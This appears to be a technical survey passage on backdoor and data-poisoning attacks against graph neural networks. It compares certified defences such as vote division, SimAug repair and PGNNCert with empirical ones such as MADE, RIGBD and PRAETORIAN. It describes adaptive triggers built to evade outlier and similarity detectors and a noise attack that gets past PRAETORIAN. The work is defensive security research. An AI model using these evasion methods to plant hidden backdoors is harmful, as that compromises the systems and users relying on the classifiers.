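A larger number doesn't always mean a stronger defence, even among the comparable rows, because the budgets count different things. A budget of 13 edges and nodes covers any trigger of four existing nodes, while a budget of fewer than five training graphs covers triggers of any size in those graphs, as well as false labels. The ST-GPA numbers are maximums, reached only when the vote is unanimous.

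Reported accuracy also varies between papers. Li and Wang report that division into 80 parts reduces accuracy on the large Amazon graph from 0.72 to 0.68. Lai and colleagues report 0.84 with 100 parts and describe their settings as the same. This gap of 0.16 is unexplained, and it is four times the 0.04 loss that Li and Wang attribute to the defence.

#### Three new nodes

The usual trigger on a node classifier is easy to certify against at test time. When the graph is divided by node, a trigger of three new nodes can change at most three votes, however many edges those nodes have. Li and Wang certify about 70% of predictions against 200 changes, far more than one trigger needs. Their bound counts every new node in the graph, so an attacker who triggers hundreds of test nodes at once could exceed it. But in a two-layer network, only trigger nodes within two steps of a test node can influence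 its label, so counting only those would usually give a small number.

Poisoning the training data uses far more of the budget. With 40 poisoned nodes, the attacker adds 120 trigger nodes and up to 40 wrong labels, while PGNNCert covers at most 25 new nodes and no wrong labels. The label certificate of Gosch and colleagues could cover the ten poisoned nodes used in some tests on Cora, but only against relabelling.

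### The 13-node trigger under each scheme

The standard attack on Twitter puts a 13-node trigger in a 63-node test graph and in 49 of 987 training graphs. The next table gives the least demanding setting at which each scheme could certify a prediction against this attack. The first four rows cover only the trigger in the test graph, and the next three cover only the poisoned training graphs. The figures follow from results derived in earlier sections, except in the rows for random nodes and Gaussian noise.

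| Scheme | What the attack uses up | What a certificate would take | What each vote would rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling | 78 node pairs | at most 16 of 1,953 pairs per copy | about 8 edges |
| Division by edge | 78 votes | 157 parts | about 6 edges |
| Division by node | 6 votes | 13 parts | about 5 nodes and 6 edges |
| Random nodes, as in GraphProt-R | 13 of 63 nodes | 2 draws per subgraph | at most 2 nodes |
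| Splitting the training graphs | 49 votes | 98 models | 10 training graphs |
| Bagging | 49 of 987 graphs | at most 13 graphs per model | 13 training graphs |
| Gaussian noise, as in RAB | a shift of about 43 | noise with $\sigma \approx 18$ | edges hidden in noise |
| Both splits together | 55 votes | 110 models | 9 training graphs, each cut to less than one node |

If a subgraph's nodes are drawn at random, the share of subgraphs without a trigger node is $(50/63)^s$ after $s$ draws. That share is 0.63 for two draws and just under 0.50 for three, so a subgraph could contain at most two nodes.

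In the row for Gaussian noise, each node pair is a feature. Changing about 38 pairs in each of 49 graphs shifts the training data by $\sqrt{49 \times 38} \approx 43$. A unanimous vote among 1,000 networks covers a shift of about $2.46\,\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be nearly 18, even though adding or removing an edge changes a feature by only 1. Even with that much noise, the certificate would not cover the false labels.

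The table omits PGNNCert and the method that adds noise to edges because neither covers relabelled graphs. Adding noise would also work poorly on Twitter, because it hides the edges and the network has little else to learn from.

Division by node is the only scheme that needs few votes, but all 13 votes would have to agree, and each would come from a network given about a tenth of the nodes and very few of the edges. Nobody has tested whether a network can recognise fake accounts from so little of the graph.

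### Why a larger budget costs accuracy

Most of these schemes work by keeping the attacker's changes out of most votes. If each vote sees a share $q$ of the material and the attacker changes $m$ items, a vote among fixed parts can be certified only if

$$q\,m \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

because there are $1/q$ parts and the attacker must not reach more than half of them. With random samples, a share of about $(1-q)^m$ avoids every changed item. This share has to exceed one half, which requires

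$$q\,m < \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The sampled items can be edges, nodes or training graphs. To certify ten times as many changes, a defender must base each vote on about a tenth as many items. This is why random subsampling that keeps 10% of the node pairs cannot certify seven changes, and bagging that trains each network on 10% of the training graphs cannot certify seven poisoned graphs.

Triggers worsen the tradeoff between trigger size and accuracy when the budget counts edges, because each pair of nodes is a possible edge and 13 nodes have 13 times as many pairs as four nodes. Division by node avoids this by counting nodes instead.

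The accuracy lost depends on how many labels each voting model has to train on. Gosch and colleagues found that when 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML are labelled and the labels are split among 281 models, each model gets only four. The dataset has seven classes, so most models would have no examples of some classes.

The Amazon graph has nearly 62 million edges, but after division by edge into 100 parts, each node has on average only half an edge per part. Even so, Lai and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 0.830 for 30 changed edges, compared with 0.842 for none. With division by node, it was 0.835 for every budget up to 30.

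Such a flat curve could mean that the network relies mainly on the products' features and little on the edges. In that case, certifying against changed edges loses little accuracy, and an MLP would be certified automatically because it ignores edges. A comparison with an MLP would show whether this is true of the Amazon graph, but neither paper reports one.

Adding noise to the data works differently, because each vote uses all of its data in noisy form. But the tradeoff is similar, since noise strong enough to hide a trigger also hides ordinary edges.

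### AuditVotes: repairing the graph before the vote

Several methods try to recover some of the lost accuracy. Random subsampling trains the network on fragments, and ST-GPA fills in missing labels and edges. AuditVotes repairs each altered copy of the test graph before the network labels it, then discards low-confidence votes.

Lai and colleagues mainly apply it to the method from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, which they call SparseSmooth. SparseSmooth makes 10,000 random copies of the graph, adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$ and deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ in every copy. Certifying against added edges requires a high $p_+$, which badly distorts the graph. With $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$, a copy of Cora-ML has about 790,000 false edges and only about 3,200 true ones.

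#### Rewiring by similarity

AuditVotes scores each pair of nodes by how similar their features are. The best-performing version, SimAug, averages several weighted cosine similarities:

$$S_{uv} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} \cos\left(w_q \circ x_u,\ w_q \circ x_v\right).$$

Here $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, and each $w_q$ is a list of learned weights, one per feature. SimAug learns them by predicting which nodes of the training graph are linked. If $A$ is the noisy graph, with a 1 for each edge, the repaired graph is

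$$A' = A \circ (S > \tau) + (A = 0) \circ (S > \xi).$$

The first term keeps an edge only if its nodes are similar enough, and the second adds edges between very similar nodes. AuditVotes sets the two thresholds by estimating how many edges the noise has added and deleted.

The SparseSmooth certificate holds for any network, so it still holds if we treat the repair and the network together as the base classifier. But the attacker must not be able to change the features, because the repair depends on them.

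The table shows certified accuracy when the attacker can add or delete 20 edges.

| Attack | Dataset | SparseSmooth | With SimAug | With SimAug and the confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 added edges | Citeseer | 14.7% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| 20 added edges | Cora-ML | 14.0% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| 20 added edges | PubMed | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 20 deleted edges | Citeseer | 51.7% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
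| 20 deleted edges | Cora-ML | 48.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| 20 deleted edges | PubMed | 58.7% | 66.2% | 66.9% |

Lai and colleagues report a 409% improvement for added edges on Cora-ML. But the baseline is 14.0% at every budget, close to one in seven, the share of a single class. The undefended votes probably all went to one label, so almost any working classifier would show a large improvement. The gains for deleted edges are more informative because they are measured against a working baseline.

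The test with GNNCert is also convincing because its certificate involves no sampling. With 20 parts on Cora-ML, SimAug raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.0% and certified accuracy for seven changed edges from 65.1% to 74.2%. On the Amazon graph, where certified accuracy was already flat, a similar repair added less than one percentage point.

Certifying Cora-ML took about nine minutes with the SimAug repair, slightly less than without it, because the repaired graphs have fewer edges.

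#### Repairing the graph or replacing it

The formula for $A'$ also shows why these certificates are large. The repaired graph always links two nodes if their similarity is above $\xi$, the higher threshold, and never links them if it is below $\tau$. An attacker can therefore influence only the pairs in between.

On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy with SimAug for 20 added edges is the same as accuracy without an attack. The repaired graphs also have a larger share of edges within classes than the originals. On Cora-ML, this share starts at 85%, falls to 17% when noise is added, and reaches 92% after the repair. SimAug seems to build a new graph from the features more than it recovers the original.

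This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the new graph may be more useful than no graph. In tests by Gosch and colleagues, an MLP reached 73.1% on PubMed, below SimAug's 80.0%, even though the MLP had many more training labels. As with ST-GPA, a stricter test would compare SimAug with a network that builds its graph from the features alone.

#### A problem with the confidence filter

The confidence filter discards a vote if the network's confidence in its label is below a threshold. Lai and colleagues present a theorem stating that the certificate remains valid under any filter that depends only on the noisy copy. The theorem applies the usual calculation to each label's share of the remaining votes, which can make the certificate too large.

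Suppose the defender uses the same noise as above and the attacker wants to add one particular edge. Of 1,000 copies of the clean graph, about 800 lack this edge and 200 contain it. The filter keeps 400 of the copies without the edge, which all vote for label A, and 160 of those with it, which all vote for label B. Label A wins with 71% of the remaining votes, and the theorem certifies the prediction against one added edge.

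After the attacker adds the edge, about 600 copies lack it and 400 contain it. If the filter keeps the same proportions as before, A gets 300 votes and B gets 320, so the certified prediction changes.

A defender can avoid this by counting the discarded votes in the total. Label A then has 40% of all votes and B has 16%, and the calculation correctly gives no certificate. The filter might still help, but the gains would be smaller. If the published code follows the theorem, some certificates in the last column of the table are too large, but those for SimAug alone are unaffected.

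The error matters less for added edges because the threshold there is only 0.2. PubMed has three classes, so the most likely label always has a probability of at least one third, and the filter never discards a vote.

#### Does the guarantee extend to backdoors?

Lai and colleagues consider only attacks on the test graph. Without the filter, their certificate also holds for a backdoored network, because it requires no assumptions about training. It covers triggers made by changing edges among existing nodes, but not the new nodes that most attacks on node classifiers add. It gives no guarantee against poisoned training data. The experiments do not include a backdoored network.

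The paper suggests using AGNNCert's division by node to cover altered features. An altered node is harmless in most parts only because it has no outgoing edges there. If the repair links nodes with similar features, it could give the altered node outgoing edges in every part, and the attacker could then change every vote. To prevent this, the defender would have to let each part add edges only from the nodes assigned to it.

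The repair also requires informative features. It would do little for the Twitter graphs, where the only feature depends on the edges themselves.

### Unproven defences beside the certificates

The next table shows how defences performed against particular attacks. It includes random subsampling, although its certificate does not cover a trigger of this size. Accuracy is measured on clean test inputs after training on poisoned data.

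| Defence | Test | Attack success without, with | Clean accuracy without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling | Twitter, 13-node trigger | 82%, 35% | 69%, 69% |
| MADE | AIDS, Xi and colleagues' attack | 99.9%, 2.7% | 96.4%, 93.9% |
| RIGBD | OGBN-Arxiv, DPGBA | 95.6%, 0% | 65.7%, 65.2% |
| PRAETORIAN | average over four attacks and four datasets | 85.0%, 0.55% | –, 68.8% |

A certified accuracy holds for every attack within the budget, whereas the attack success rates for MADE, RIGBD and PRAETORIAN cover only the attacks tested. With that limitation, the results of these three defences look far better than those of the certified defences, and they need only one final network.

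A defense can stop attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. Subsampling certifies nothing against 13-node triggers, but it still stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

High certified accuracy does not guarantee a low attack success rate. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and 60% of the test graphs are certified and correctly classified. The other 40% could all belong to the class that the attacker wants misclassified. Up to 80% of that class could then receive the target label without contradicting any certificate.

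A fairer comparison tests both kinds of defence on the same data with the same attack. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* did this with molecule data. PGNNCert did slightly better than DShield, which has no proven guarantee, although PGNNCert's certificate did not cover the attack.

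## Whether unproven defences hold against an attacker who knows them

MADE, RIGBD and PRAETORIAN reduce attack success to nearly zero, but mostly against attackers who don't account for them. An attacker who knows the defence can design the trigger to evade it (an adaptive attack).

Advocates of certificates argue that attackers soon break unproven defences. Zhang and colleagues gave this as their reason for developing the subsampling certificate. In the RIGBD paper, Zhang, Lin and colleagues partly agree. They write that unproven defences generally work well in practice, but that adaptive attacks may get around them. They add that certified defences often perform worse because their assumptions are hard to meet.

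*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* argues the opposite for PRAETORIAN. The defence looks for a strong influence on the prediction, which the paper claims every working trigger needs. An attacker who hides this influence supposedly has to accept either a low success rate or a visible loss of clean accuracy.

### Seven defences against ordinary attacks

The main precedent concerns attacks that mislead a network by adding or deleting edges, without a trigger. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) categorises 49 published defences and reports that almost none were tested against an adaptive attack. The tests usually used static attacks, in which the attacker did not adjust the edge changes to the defence.

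The study tests seven of the 49 defences, chosen to span the main techniques, each against a custom attack. Some attacks alter the test graph and others the training graph, and they target either single nodes or accuracy across the whole graph. All seven were less robust than reported, and their accuracy was significantly lower than under the usual attacks. An undefended GCN did better than some of them.

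Researchers can also use the altered graphs from these attacks to check new defences quickly. A robust model should withstand all of them, but a model that does may still fail against an attack designed for it, because these graphs were designed to defeat other defences.

These results apply only partly to backdoors. A backdoor attacker's task is harder in some ways, because the network has to learn the trigger, the trigger has to work on new inputs, and clean accuracy has to stay high. Each requirement gives the defender something to look for. But the attacker can also act both in training and at test time, and can often add new nodes with any features. Attacks that only alter edges show that a static test can make a weak defence look strong, but they can't show whether a trigger would escape isolation or survive unlearning.

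### Triggers designed to evade a defence

Graph backdoor attacks have also been redesigned to evade known defences. A defender can stop most of Xi and colleagues' attacks by removing edges between dissimilar nodes, so UGBA makes its trigger nodes similar to their targets. These trigger nodes are still outliers in the graph as a whole, so a defender can remove them with an outlier detector. DPGBA learns to evade this detector as well.

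The table averages the attack success rates that Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured on six graphs. GNNGuard, a defence against ordinary attacks, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Defence | Xi and colleagues' attack | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| Removing edges between dissimilar nodes | 13% | 95% | 91% |
| Removing outliers | 0.4% | 0.3% | 94% |
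| GNNGuard | 28% | 87% | 76% |
| RIGBD | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Attacks designed to evade the two simple defences, removing dissimilar edges and removing outliers, succeed almost as often as they do against no defence. This supports the certification side, but neither case shows outsiders breaking a mature defence. The UGBA paper also proposed removing dissimilar edges, and the DPGBA paper also proposed removing outliers, perhaps mainly to show why a stealthier attack was needed.

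#### RIGBD and MADE

The bottom row of the table does not show that RIGBD withstands an attacker who knows about it, because all three attacks are older than RIGBD. Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes, the trigger size and the number of trigger edges, but did not test an attacker who knew that the defender would drop edges at random.

The later tests in which RIGBD left an average attack success rate of 55.4% do not fill this gap, because they use the same three attacks and random subgraphs, none of which targets RIGBD. They also come from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which proposes a competing defence. It applies outlier removal only during training, although a defender can also use it on the test graph. In that setup, outlier removal leaves Xi and colleagues' attack on Cora with a success rate of 98.5%, compared with 0.04% in the RIGBD paper. The test procedure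 may therefore affect the results as much as the attacker's knowledge does.

Lin and colleagues' main graph classification results for MADE come from tests against Xi and colleagues' attack, which does not try to hide its triggers. MADE isolates graphs whose linked nodes are unusually dissimilar, but an attacker can avoid this by training triggers to be similar to their surroundings, as UGBA does. MADE did stop UGBA in node classification, but it used a different check there, so it is unclear whether the graph classification version would work against such triggers.

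*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* has the closest test for graph classification. Its attacker anticipates a chemistry check on the training data, and the attack still works when the defender adds other defences afterwards.

### Informed attacks on PRAETORIAN

The tests of PRAETORIAN are much more extensive, but its own developers designed and ran them. The table gives the results for four kinds of informed attacker. The one-node row shows the most successful of three variants, and the row for weaker training triggers is an average over five settings.

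| Attacker's approach | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PRAETORIAN | Clean accuracy, PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence's architecture | 72.3% | 3.0% | 83.2% |
| Trains triggers against a copy of the defence model | 98.1% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Uses one-node triggers and no false labels | 53.7% | 18.1% | 83.1% |
| Uses weaker triggers in training than at test time | 85.3% | 0% | 82.4% |
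| Uses several target labels, with DPGBA | 90.4% | 0% | 82.9% |
| Uses several target labels, with UGBA | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.9% |

Although the attacker who copied the defence model achieved 0%, two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial detection. The third exposed the trigger once the defence spread the suspicion scores along the edges. An attacker who only wanted to cause errors would have succeeded, because the attack also reduced clean accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. Even a network trained on a clean graph reached only 66.2% on the triggered test graph.

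This result is also unlikely to be the worst case. The attacker with a copy of the defence had a success rate of 0%, while the attacker using one-node triggers reached 18.1%. An attacker with full knowledge could have chosen the one-node attack, so the search for the best trigger must have missed better options. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also argues that good adaptive attacks are hard to design. When an adaptive attack fails, the reason may be a strong defence or a weak attack.

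A certificate avoids this ambiguity within its budget, because the proof allows for an attacker who knows everything about the defence. But such an attacker also knows the budget and can use a larger trigger. Outside the budget, a certified defence also has to be judged by experiments.

#### Is 18.1% a limit?

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* concludes that attackers using one-node triggers and correct labels can achieve a success rate of no more than 18.1%. But this is the highest rate in its experiments, and a better attack could exceed it. Other researchers have published attacks designed for correctly labelled nodes, but the paper reports that no public code was found for them and uses adapted versions of UGBA and DPGBA instead.

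The 18.1% attack success rate is also an average over five runs, reported without error bars. In the same test, an average of exactly 80% of the nodes the defence flagged were triggers. This could mean that the defence flagged only triggers in four runs and found no triggers in the fifth. If so, attack success in the fifth run may have been well above 18.1%.

The defence also leaves training unchanged unless at least five highly suspicious nodes share a label. This threshold protects clean graphs from false alarms, and the paper argues that a backdoor usually needs more examples than that. But the smallest attacks it tested had ten poisoned nodes, so the experiments don't show what happens below the threshold.

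#### An attack that gets through

One attack by an adversary who knows how PRAETORIAN works defeats it. The attacker adds random noise to the trigger nodes' features, which makes those features harder to reconstruct from their surroundings. The noise also weakens the trigger pattern, so the attacker compensates with more poisoned nodes or much larger triggers.

On Cora, attack success stays at or below 20% with up to 40 poisoned nodes. It can reach 80% with at least 80 poisoned nodes or a large trigger, but clean accuracy then falls by at least ten percentage points on average. On PubMed, 80% success requires about 640 poisoned nodes or triggers of about 50 nodes, but the average drop in clean accuracy can be as small as two points. The paper's abstract gives only the larger drop.

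Eighty nodes are 3.7% of the Cora training graph, and 640 are 4.1% of the PubMed one. The attacker therefore poisons a similar share of each graph, but the attack may be much easier on PubMed. The paper responds that a simple check on the number of edges per node would expose so many additions. That is plausible for large triggers, but the paper reports no test of such a check or of an attacker who expects one.

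### Is a hidden trigger too weak to work?

PRAETORIAN's theorem applies only to triggers with a large total influence, so the claimed dilemma holds only if every working trigger has a large total influence. The theorem does not prove this, but assumes that a successful trigger typically shifts the network's output by at least a "detectable" amount.

How large a shift the attacker needs depends on the node. Suppose that the current class leads the target class by $m$ in the network's output scores. The cheapest way to close this gap is to lower one score by $m/2$ and raise the other by $m/2$, so the total shift $\Delta$ must satisfy

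$$\|\Delta\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Overturning a lead of 4 requires a shift of about 2.8, but overturning a lead of 0.2 requires only 0.14. Some ordinary neighbours may well shift predictions by more than 0.14, so a trigger could work on nodes where the network is uncertain without having an unusual influence. The dilemma holds only where the required shift is larger than the influence of ordinary nodes, which has to be measured on each graph.

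DPGBA's triggers succeeded about a third of the time on Cora even in a network trained without poison, which is some evidence that ordinary-looking triggers can work. Retraining against the target label may still stop them, but that protection is separate from detection.

#### Influence in training and at test time

Another gap in the argument is that the defender looks for the trigger's influence in the training graph, while the trigger has to change predictions at test time. If a poisoned node already belongs to the target class, the network may predict that class with or without the trigger. Hiding the trigger then has little effect on the node's prediction during training, even if the same trigger would later change the prediction for a node from another class.

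The one-node attack is a good test of this because a single trigger node has no others to combine with, so by the theorem all of the influence must come from that node. The table shows how many of these triggers PRAETORIAN found for the DPGBA variant.

| Poisoned nodes | Nodes per trigger | Attack success, no defence | Trigger nodes found | Attack success, PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 53.7% | 26% | 18.1% |
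| 20 | 1 | 70.9% | 31% | 15.8% |
| 40 | 1 | 67.0% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 80 | 1 | 61.6% | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 80.3% | 98% | 0.1% |

With 20 poisoned nodes, the attack succeeds 71% of the time against an undefended network. PRAETORIAN misses more than two-thirds of the trigger nodes but still keeps attack success at 15.8%. The retraining is probably responsible, since it weakens the backdoor even when the defender has found only some of the triggers. RIGBD's retraining had the same effect.

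The other rows support a weaker form of the dilemma. Adding a second trigger node raises the attack's success rate without a defence from 54% to 80%, but exposes nearly all the triggers. Poisoning more nodes also makes them easier to find. Using weaker triggers in training than at test time doesn't help the attacker either. In the most extreme version of that test, PRAETORIAN found only 65% of the poisoned nodes, but the attack's success rate was still zero.

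#### Can the defender see the loss of accuracy?

The dilemma also relies on the defender noticing a fall in clean accuracy. The defender has only the poisoned data, so they cannot compare the result with a network trained on clean data. Some loss is also normal for attacks that do not try to evade PRAETORIAN. Across the four attacks and four datasets in PRAETORIAN's main experiments, clean accuracy without a defence is on average 1.6 percentage points lower than after clean training, and Xi and colleagues' attack lowers it by 7.7 points on Cora.

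A defender who knows roughly what accuracy to expect might still be suspicious of a ten-point drop. A two-point drop, the smallest that the noise attack causes on PubMed, would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different training run or data split.
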